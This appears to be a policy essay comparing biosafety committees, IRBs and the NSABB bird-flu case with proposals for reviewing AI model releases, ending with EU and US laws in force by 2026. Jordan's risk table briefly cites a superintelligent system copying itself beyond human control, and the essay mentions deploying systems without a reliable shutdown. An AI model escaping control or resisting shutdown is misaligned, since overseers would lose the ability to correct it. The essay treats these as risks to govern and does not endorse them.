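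In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

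According to the National Library of Medicine, many scientists protested the moratorium but everyone observed it, and it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The request was probably easier to accept because it was narrow and a meeting to reconsider it was only months away. Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, so some of the people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments. OpenAI had no such agreement with its rivals when it withheld GPT-2.

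### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the research could resume if laboratories took precautions.

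The Asilomar participants' main principle was to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels. For minimal-risk work, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. For high-risk work, they needed airlocks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. The participants also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria too delicate to survive outside a laboratory. They thought a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should not yet be attempted under any conditions.

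The Asilomar participants expected risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they started with stricter protections and planned to adjust them as evidence came in. They had no power to enforce these protections, and could only urge scientists to use their statement as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes.

### How NIH made the rules stick

The guidelines NIH issued in June 1976 replaced the Asilomar recommendations and were stricter, according to the summary of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. NIH kept the idea of physical and biological barriers but defined each more exactly. At the middle of three biological levels, for example, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The strictest level required confirming the bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals. Requirements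 like these are much easier to check than the Partnership on AI's request for reflection proportional to a paper's contribution.

NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the research. At first the guidelines were binding only on projects NIH funded. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow them too, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) reports.

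Under the current text (NIH, 2024), an institution that takes any NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must apply the guidelines to all such research it conducts or sponsors, including projects that a charity or company pays for. If one project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for other research of this kind at the same institution, or require its approval for each project in advance. Because one laboratory's violation can lose other laboratories their grants, a university has a strong reason to supervise them all.

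The guidelines met the first three tests of a binding norm fairly well for funded institutions, because they set specific duties, required a review committee and carried a costly penalty. They also covered scientists who had thought the moratorium foolish, if their institutions sought federal money.

### The companies outside the rules

Private firms that took no such money were free to ignore the guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, examined this gap in its 1981 report *Impacts of Applied Genetics*. It found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules but pointed out that NIH could have done little if they had. NIH's advisory committee had also lacked an expert on fermentation, although companies would be growing engineered organisms in large vats.

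NIH did not want to regulate industry. Its director said in June 1980 that the agency had to avoid becoming a regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that an agency devoted to promoting research would police companies aggressively.

More than four decades later, NIH still only "encourages" companies it does not fund to comply, and it relaxes a conflict-of-interest rule for those that volunteer. University committee members cannot help approve a project in which they have a direct financial interest, but at a volunteering company, committee members from the company can if they are not working on the project.

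Some companies came under binding rules in other ways. A company that accepts NIH money for this kind of research has the same duties as a university. The National Academies note that state and local governments also applied the guidelines or versions of them. A local law can bind a company that has never applied for a grant.

Laws on products applied more broadly. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, required a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even if it was identical to one already on the market. Other laws were harder to apply. The workplace safety act applied to recognised hazards or significant risks, so the Department of Labor could not use it against a hypothetical danger. In December 1977, the Environmental Protection Agency gave conflicting answers, two weeks apart, on whether a law about chemicals could cover living organisms.

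Companies therefore faced firmer rules when selling products than when doing research. This is almost the reverse of the AI proposals of 2020–2022, most of which dealt with papers or research access and left products for later.

### What a biosafety committee does

Every institution covered by the guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five members, who together must be able to judge the safety of the research. At least two members, such as local health officials, must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Institutions that do high-containment work must also appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories.

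The committee starts with the microbe's risk group. Group 1 does not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 4 is likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no treatment or vaccine. The committee then considers what the researcher plans to do, since an experiment can make a mild microbe more dangerous. NIH sets six levels of review:

| Example | What the researcher needs |
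|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on | Approval from the committee and the NIH director |
| Copying genes for the most lethal toxins | Approval from the committee and an NIH office |
| Putting recombinant DNA into human volunteers | Approval from the committee and any other responsible authority |
| Adding genes to a microbe that causes disease | Approval from the committee |
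| Creating altered mice that need only basic containment | Notice to the committee on starting |
| Buying altered mice | Nothing under these guidelines |

A microbiologist who wants to make a dangerous bacterium resistant to the main drug against it, a trait it does not acquire naturally, needs approval from both the biosafety committee and the NIH director before starting. The microbiologist sends the details to NIH, which publishes the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment and sets the containment conditions. A colleague who wants to add a harmless gene to mice can file a signed registration form and begin the same day, without waiting for the committee to review it.

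This grading leaves more time for dangerous cases, unlike a conference checklist applied equally to every paper. However, researchers first classify their own experiments and may get it wrong. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells those who are unsure to register their experiments anyway.

Outsiders have some ways to check the committees. Institutions must report serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and anyone can report a breach. In 2025 NIH began requiring institutions to post committee minutes publicly, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). But the institution chooses the members, subject to NIH's approval, and most of them can be its own employees. These employees may be reluctant to obstruct a colleague who brings in a lot of money, a problem Stanford's grant reviewers also faced.

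### Jordan's committee for AI research

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) complained that people kept calling for AI review boards without saying how one would work. She compared the committees that oversee research on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA, and concluded that the biosafety committee might be the "best analogue".

Jordan argued that biosafety committees deal with the most uncertain science of the three. They also sort experiments into clear categories. Human-subjects committees have vaguer ideas of risk, and researchers have found that their demands can differ widely as a result. AI researchers were spread unevenly across states and countries, so Jordan thought they especially needed categories that meant the same thing everywhere. She also liked that the biosafety system could send difficult cases to a national body and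 had experience with research that could be turned into weapons.

Jordan adapted the four biological risk groups, which classify pathogens by how serious a disease they cause and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. She defined harm as interference with people's ability to make decisions, their welfare or their sense of self, or with the welfare of animals.

| AI risk group | Expected harm | Example |
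|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A game that adjusts to its player |
| 2 | Limited, if people take precautions in time | Autocorrect that weakens users' grammar; diagnostic software that weakens doctors' skills |
| 3 | Significant, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | A machine that forms emotional bonds, as in the film *AI* |
| 4 | Irreparable, with countermeasures a distant prospect | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control |

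Under Jordan's plan, a student taking apart an existing low-risk system would only notify the local committee. A laboratory testing a new group 2 program, with no people involved, would need the committee's approval. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would generally also go to a federal committee, as would any plan to deploy a system without a reliable way to shut it down. The local committee would have at least seven members. As AI became more capable, one of them would speak "for" the AI systems, much as vets speak for laboratory animals. Jordan also wanted a single public database of AI research projects, modelled on clinical trial registries.

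Jordan based the federal committee on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had held public hearings on the most contentious projects. But in 2018 NIH proposed ending that committee's review of individual gene-transfer experiments, and in April 2019, six months before Jordan's paper appeared, it turned the committee into a broader forum for discussing new technologies. This weakened the comparison. The NIH director still had to approve the riskiest experiments, and that power would have been a better model for what Jordan wanted. She recognised that Congress would have to authorise a federal AI committee, and warned that one attached to a weak agency might lack the power to enforce its decisions.

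Foundation models are hard to place in Jordan's groups. The same language model can correct spelling, which she put in group 2, and act as an affectionate companion, which seems to belong in group 3. For organisms built from several sources, NIH's rule of thumb is to first consider the highest risk group among the sources. If a committee classified a foundation model by its riskiest likely use, almost every large model would probably go to the federal committee, which would soon have more cases than it could handle.

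The groups also barely cover fraud or disinformation, two of the main worries about GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jordan dealt with misuse separately, through a declaration researchers would attach to their applications. Her design was for research and deployment, and she did not discuss whether a developer should publish a model's weights.

### The Partnership on AI's risk levels

The Partnership on AI cited Jordan's paper in 2021 when it suggested sorting AI research into levels like those in biology. The Partnership on AI listed six features that might put research at a higher level:

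- it makes some activity vastly easier to do at scale
- it affects vulnerable communities or uses protected characteristics such as race
- it is a significant advance in a contentious area
- it departs radically from the usual designs in machine learning
- it allows a machine to impersonate people or their abilities
- its applications could infringe human rights or weaken institutions

This list suits foundation models better than Jordan's groups do. GPT-3 would have met at least two of the criteria, because it made plausible text much cheaper to produce in bulk and could imitate human writers. The Partnership hoped levels would help funders decide what to support and publishers choose which papers needed extra review.

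But the Partnership did not say how many features would put a project at a given level, or what a researcher would have to do there. A biologist who learns that an experiment belongs at the highest containment level knows that it requires a laboratory with an airlock, whereas an AI researcher would have learned only that the project deserved "additional scrutiny".

The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about the risks of their research, but they still assigned provisional risk levels and expected to correct them. Their example weakens the case for delay based on disagreement about which AI research was risky. However, microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs, while AI researchers had no comparable precautions to attach to each level. Developing those precautions may have been more urgent than reaching agreement about the risks.

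### Containing a model

The comparison with biology works best for the problem of escape. Engineered bacteria might multiply until no one could contain them, and once a model's weights are public, people can copy them endlessly. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers is doing roughly what a high-containment laboratory does.

Biologists want their bacteria to stay in the lab, where they can finish the experiment and publish the results. AI developers usually build models for other people to use, and some build them solely to give away the weights. The closest biological parallel is the deliberate release of an engineered organism into the environment, which the Office of Technology Assessment still listed in 1981 as a problem for the future. Biologists could also weaken their bacteria so that an escape would do less harm, whereas developers have no dependable way to make stolen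 or copied weights stop working.

Berg and his colleagues also had a personal reason to be careful, because laboratory workers might have been the first to fall ill. By contrast, when someone uses a language model for fraud, the victims are usually strangers to its developer.

### Funding, numbers and speed

NIH's main means of enforcement, the threat to cut off grants, was also largely missing in AI because the companies that trained most of the largest models between 2020 and 2022 spent private money. BigScience was a partial exception because it trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. A funder could have required review as a condition of using the machine, but this would not have affected OpenAI or Google.

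Paul Berg could bring many of the leading researchers together at Asilomar in 1975. In 2022 only a few organisations could train a model as large as GPT-3, so a similar meeting of developers was feasible. The difficulty comes after release, when thousands of people can modify open weights at home.

Large numbers alone do not make a system of committees unworkable. Jordan counted 1,362 registered biosafety committees in September 2019. But each belonged to an institution that could supervise its researchers and often had funding to lose, so an independent developer like Kilcher would have had no committee to ask.

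AI developers also released new models in less time than biologists had taken to write their rules. NIH published its guidelines two years after the call for a moratorium, while OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 only 16 months after it announced GPT-2. Rules begun when GPT-2 was announced would have come too late for GPT-3's release if they had also taken two years.

### Who set the agenda

Critics have long complained that scientists at Asilomar decided which questions counted and left the public out. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* deals with infection, ecological damage and containment, but does not mention biological weapons or altering human genes. If the problem is laboratory safety, scientists are the obvious people to solve it, and everyone else can only react to their solution. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona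 State University, and others repeated the criticism in 2025, on the conference's fiftieth anniversary.

NIH's first advisory committee had a similarly narrow task. It was supposed to recommend guidelines for experiments, not to consider wider ethical questions or whether the research should go ahead. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the committee had only one nonscientist when it produced the original guidelines. It also lacked experts in epidemiology and infectious disease at first, even though it was worried about epidemics.

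The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless thought the guidelines a reasonable solution for academic research. It suggested that involving the public from the start would probably have slowed the process, and that molecular biologists, eager to use the new technique, might have abandoned their self-restraint. Scientists had also accepted the burden of showing that their experiments were acceptably safe. Congress could have reconsidered the whole approach in 1977, but its main bills assumed that the research would continue under regulation, and none became law.

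Defenders can also cite the National Library of Medicine, which credits the guidelines with avoiding problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. This record is good evidence that the rules did not cripple the science, but weaker evidence that they prevented accidents. Experience showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal, so the organisms would have caused little trouble anyway.

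The public later got a larger role. In 1978 the government reorganised NIH's committee, and by September 1980 eight of its 24 members came from law, public policy, the environment and public or occupational health. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, nine citizens with no expertise in recombinant DNA spent six months hearing from scientists on both sides. Their recommendations were close to NIH's guidelines. The similarity supports the scientists' judgement about safety but undermines the excuse that the subject was too technical for outsiders.

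The criticism therefore seems fair about the agenda, but less fair about the safety rules. Anyone copying the model for AI could have included outsiders from the start. Jordan's design required only one of the committee's seven members to come from the community, a smaller share than NIH requires. She also did not want the committee to settle disputes about the overall value of AI research.

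## Institutional review boards and the US biosecurity advisory board as models

Jordan preferred biosafety committees but noted that people who wanted a review board for AI often proposed an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on human subjects. The Partnership on AI considered IRBs in 2021 and decided against them, at least for now. It was more interested in the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. An IRB can stop a study before it starts, whereas the NSABB can only give advice, and in its best-known case it did so after the experiments were finished.

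### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service tracked the effects of untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men their diagnosis and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. Jordan notes that nobody outside the study evaluated it and that the men had no safeguards.

The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, had already made voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and two years later the doctor Henry Beecher described numerous experiments that had put patients at undue risk, usually without their knowledge. The Tuskegee study still continued until the press exposed it, about 25 years after the Nuremberg Code, which suggests that a code can do little when nobody enforces it.

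Congress responded in 1974 by setting up a commission on research ethics. The commission's *Belmont Report* set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Respect for persons is the basis for informed consent, and justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits.

The *Belmont Report* had no legal force of its own. In 1991 the Common Rule set enforceable requirements for human-subjects research that 18 federal departments and agencies sponsored in the US or abroad. That was 19 years after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study, although the health department had issued its own regulations in 1974.

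### What an IRB can stop

Researchers send the board a protocol that explains the purpose of the study, how they will choose their subjects, what they will do to them, and how they will obtain consent and protect the data. The board can exempt harmless studies and takes worrying ones to a full meeting. It has at least five members from varied backgrounds, one of whom has no other connection with the institution. According to Jordan, it approves a study only if:

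- the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects
- those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits
- the choice of subjects is fair
- the researchers will obtain informed consent and document it, unless the board waives this

A study that needs approval from an institutional review board cannot begin without it. University officials can overrule the board's approval of a study but not its rejection. A researcher who skips the review may face a charge of misconduct, and journals may refuse or retract the paper. The board that the Stanford researchers proposed would have far less power, since a developer could ignore its advice.

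An IRB oversees only the treatment of human subjects. If Kilcher had run his experiment at a university subject to the Common Rule, a board would probably have stopped the bots, because the people on 4chan had not agreed to take part. It would have had much less authority over the release of the model's weights, because under the Common Rule boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces.

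### Why the Partnership on AI looked elsewhere

The Partnership on AI gave four reasons why IRBs were poorly suited to dealing with the downstream consequences of AI research.

One objection to using institutional review boards (IRBs) as a model was that private money paid for much of the research, so the federal rules did not apply. Even where the rules applied, they exempted second-hand data, such as the text that developers use to train language models, and quality assurance, which might describe a lot of corporate work. But these objections concern the scope of the law, which Congress could change. The Food and Drug Administration already requires IRB approval for clinical trials of new drugs, including those funded entirely by companies. It can require this because a company needs its permission to sell a drug. No US agency had a similar power over language models in 2021.

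The Partnership's most serious objection is that IRBs generally consider only the risks to participants. A developer can train a language model without recruiting participants, which would leave an ordinary IRB with nobody to protect. A board could also consider risks to everyone else, but it would need different members and criteria. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was an attempt to build such a board.

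The lack of a global standard is a weaker objection, because it applies to any national law. Countries run their ethics boards differently, and an American rule would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. The Partnership's own recommendations avoided this problem only by being voluntary. The Common Rule also applies to American-funded research abroad, so a funder can set conditions on work outside its own country's jurisdiction.

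Finally, the Partnership called IRBs complex and resource-intensive. They do take a lot of work, but Jordan counted 11,913 of them registered with the US government in September 2019, so institutions can evidently run them on a large scale. The work involved would justify not reviewing every NeurIPS submission, but it is a poor reason to exempt the few models as large as GPT-3.

Advocates of IRBs proposed that companies set up their own, which was a simpler way around the problem of private funding. The Partnership cites Reid Blackman's 2021 Harvard Business Review article, *If your company uses AI, it needs an institutional review board*. Companies could do this without a new law, and an internal board might well catch problems that engineers had missed. But the company would choose the board's members and could overrule or dissolve it. A university also appoints its own IRB, but it cannot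 rewrite the federal criteria or override the IRB's refusal.

Jordan mentions the legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission to govern research on "software that can harm". Such a commission might have had the independence that a company's board lacks, but Congress would have had to create it. The Partnership left open the possibility that something like an IRB would become feasible later.

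### Two papers on bird flu

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. It has up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement. It mainly deals with "dual-use" research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm.

In 2011 the board faced its hardest case, two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from birds, and it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. The US government had funded both projects. Until then,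 scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors asked the board for its opinion on the papers, but Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that US officials did.

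In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if they left out the details others would need to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which certain authorised researchers would still have received the full versions. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

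The World Health Organization brought 22 experts together in Geneva in February 2012. They favoured publishing both papers in full, against the board's advice, which the US government had adopted as its official position (Butler, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). Keiji Fukuda of the WHO said that redacting the papers would be very difficult, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at the meeting, then revised their papers.

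The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers and received a classified security briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific corrections.

The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that US censorship of the results might make other countries less willing to share information about flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that his viruses could spread through the air while remaining about as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because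 existing surveillance was too slow to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

On 20 April the director of NIH and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice, as *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Advice after the work is done

By the time the board saw the papers, the laboratories already had the viruses in their freezers, and Fouchier had told a conference that the experiment had worked. Redacting the papers could have made the method harder to copy, but it could not have hidden that such a virus was possible or made an accidental release of the existing viruses less likely.

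The board also had few options. It wanted health officials and other scientists with a legitimate need to see the details, but there was no secure system for sharing them. In March the NSABB called such a system a "critical need". Without one, the journals had to either publish the methods for everyone or withhold them from people who might use them to prevent a pandemic.

A late refusal also seemed unfair. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding a publicly funded project's results after the researchers had submitted them. David Fidler, a professor of international law, said the US had "funded this research and then wanted to censor it" (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*). If the government had asked its questions before awarding the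 grants, it could have required changes to the experiments or declined to fund them.

The board had new data, revised papers and a better idea of the possible benefits, which were good reasons to change its advice, so the reversal alone is not strong evidence that it gave in to pressure. But it had been under pressure to reverse since mid-February, and six members dissented despite the new information.

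The NSABB concluded that researchers and officials should deal with dual-use problems early, before a paper was ready for publication. The government was already moving in that direction and had released new guidelines for dual-use research the day before the reversal, Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The guidelines called for closer scrutiny of federally funded projects that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and could have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Epstein notes that they would have covered the ferret experiments.

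A year later, the health department added stricter conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's. Researchers had to show, among other things, that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method would answer the same question. Officials above the funding agency reviewed each proposal and could block its funding. Epstein considers the condition about natural evolution the most important, because a pathogen that would never arise in nature threatens people only if somebody builds it.

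### What the Partnership took from the case

The Partnership on AI's *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020) is about the bird-flu dispute. In its white paper five months later, the Partnership drew two warnings from the dispute. The first was that the NSABB was an American body, so AI would need equivalents in other countries. The second was that nobody knew whether the journals would have followed the board's original advice, because the board had reversed it.

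The biosecurity board's advice clearly had some effect, though how much is uncertain. The government endorsed it, and the journals held the papers for months while the argument continued. OpenAI's critics in 2019 had no such influence over GPT-2. However, the journals did not own the research and lost little by delaying it, so they had reasons to cooperate that an AI company might not share.

Despite its doubts, the Partnership encouraged the AI community to explore whether a similar body might be appropriate. AI research was also dual-use, and the board did more than judge individual papers. For example, it had published guidance on how laboratories could strengthen a culture of responsibility. The US had created the board only after terrorist attacks, and the Partnership hoped the AI community would not wait for an equivalent disaster.

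The suggestion of a standing advisory board was sensible, partly because such a board has members and procedures in place before a difficult case arises. The NSABB could also receive classified information about who might misuse the research, which a conference's ethics reviewers could not. OpenAI had no comparable body to consult when it was deciding how to handle GPT-2. But the main lesson of the bird-flu case was about when to review research, and the Partnership's separate advice to review projects early addresses that better than an advisory board would.

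### US oversight of dual-use biology in 2025 and 2026

The US has since moved from reviewing dangerous experiments to refusing to fund them. In May 2025 the White House ordered a stricter policy on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful, and NIH suspended funding for such projects the next month. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, also mentions bills in both houses to create an independent board that would have to approve federal funding for high-risk biology.

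The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replaces earlier rules, including those of 2012. Researchers must state in writing if a project might fall into this category, and a new independent body reviews the proposal before the agency decides whether to fund it. Researchers who discover partway through a project that it may fall into this category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

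Microbiologists have objected to the breadth of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology said it would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Agencies had until October to set up the review body, but by early December there was no public report that it had begun work. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance.

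Private laboratories remain largely outside the rules. The U.S. Government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight but does not require it, though it warns that failing to do so could hurt their chances of later federal funding. It concedes that stopping all such research would take an act of Congress. Publication is also still lightly regulated. Journals "could consider" stricter review of risky papers, so an editor who received another paper like the ferret study would have nearly as much discretion as in 2011.

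The NSABB itself has become less active. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* lists five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meetings since November 2024. Federal law requires the board to exist, but its charter expires after two years unless the government renews it. The latest charter that NIH lists dates from April 2024, and the new policy does not mention the board.

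The Partnership had suggested the biosecurity board as a model for AI, and the board's last listed assignment was about AI. The government asked it how to reduce the risk that computer models would help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and told it to consider model releases and structured access. NIH lists no report on the subject.

### What a release board would need

The two precedents and the newer biosecurity body differ from the Stanford proposal in whom they cover, when they act and what they can do.

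| Body | Who must submit | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Researchers who study human subjects with federal money | Before the study | Can forbid it |
| NSABB, 2011–2012 | Nobody; others referred the papers to it | Before publication, after the experiments | Advice to the government and journals |
| Independent body under the 2026 policy | Applicants for federal money whose work might make a pathogen more dangerous | Before funding | Advice to the agency that awards the money |
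| Stanford's proposed board | Outside researchers who want access to a model | After the developer has built the model | Advice to the developer |

A board that reviewed developers' own releases would, like the NSABB, see the work when it was nearly finished. Late review is less of a handicap for AI models because API access already provides roughly the controlled sharing that the NSABB wanted but could not find. Testing a finished model also reveals abilities that nobody could have predicted from a research plan.

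But if review waits until release, the developer will already have spent a great deal on training and will want a return on it, and somebody could steal the weights while the board deliberates. A check before training could cover security and the choice of training data while these are still easy to change. IRBs similarly approve a study in advance and can monitor it afterwards.

Money would probably not be the main obstacle to setting up an AI review board. The 2024 charter of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) estimated its running costs at about $147,000 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time. An AI board that only gave advice could be similarly cheap, though one that tested models itself would cost far more.

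Making developers submit their models and wait for an answer would have been much harder. IRBs and the 2026 policy both depend heavily on federal funding, and the bird-flu papers came from federally funded researchers who wanted to publish in journals. The largest AI companies needed neither grants nor journals, so a release board would have needed authority over them from a law or a contract they had already signed.

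## Which requests later became commitments and laws

Since 2022, legislators in Europe and the United States have given regulators some of the authority over developers that a release board would have needed. Between them, the Partnership on AI, the Stanford researchers and the three companies had asked developers to document weaknesses, assess risk before release, publish usage rules, share lessons, give outside researchers access and submit to outside review. By December 2026, EU or California law required some version of documentation, risk assessment, published usage rules and incident reports, at least from the largest developers. Research access and outside review still depended mostly on the developer's consent.

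### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have both staff and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Cohere signed that September, but AI21 Labs never did.

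In October 2023, the Partnership on AI published its guidance for deploying foundation models, covering the products it had left out in 2021. The Partnership asked more of developers as their models became more capable and more open, and advised those with the most advanced models to start with restricted access or a staged release. This guidance was also voluntary.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The 2022 joint statement had included no test result that should delay a launch. But each company in Seoul chose its own thresholds, and no outsider could enforce them.

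### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models, roughly its term for foundation models, since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of these models, demand information from them, evaluate the models and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

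California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) outlines the law, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has the full text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act, which isn't in force yet, repeats many of California's definitions word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

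| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing used in training | Over 10²³ operations for basic duties, over 10²⁵ for "systemic risk" duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | Any | Most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue |
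| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Open weights | Exempt from some basic duties, but not from systemic-risk duties | No exemption | No exemption |

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. It would count as a general-purpose model in the EU, but it is below the systemic-risk threshold by a factor of about 30 and below the American threshold by a factor of about 300. OPT-175B and BLOOM were similar in size. None of the models that the 2020–2022 proposals were about would have triggered the risk-assessment duties in these laws.

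Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger, so the laws include ways to correct their thresholds. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions.

The thresholds would also have exempted Yannic Kilcher, who made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning another developer's model. In the EU, someone who does this normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Kilcher used far less than that.

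A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million in California. California's penalty clause also covers only companies above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trained a model this large would have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents, but would face no fine under that clause if it didn't.

### Documenting weaknesses

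The White House signatories promised to describe their models' limitations in public. The EU made part of this a legal duty. *Article 53* of its AI Act requires providers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers must also keep their evaluation results on file for regulators.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires documentation close to what Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommended in 2022, but fewer people can read it. Business customers receive it, and regulators can ask for it. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

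Developers of open models don't have to prepare this documentation if the licence is free and open-source, the weights are public, and the model poses no systemic risk. Meta's OPT-175B would not have qualified, because its weights were gated and its licence was non-commercial.

California requires less. By the time a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to cover known flaws. The developer can leave out a tendency to write insecure code, which the three companies had given as an example of a weakness worth documenting, unless it bears on catastrophic risk.

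### Assessing risk before release

The Seoul pledge to assess severe risks has become law in the EU and California. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks they discover. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of the assessments and their results.

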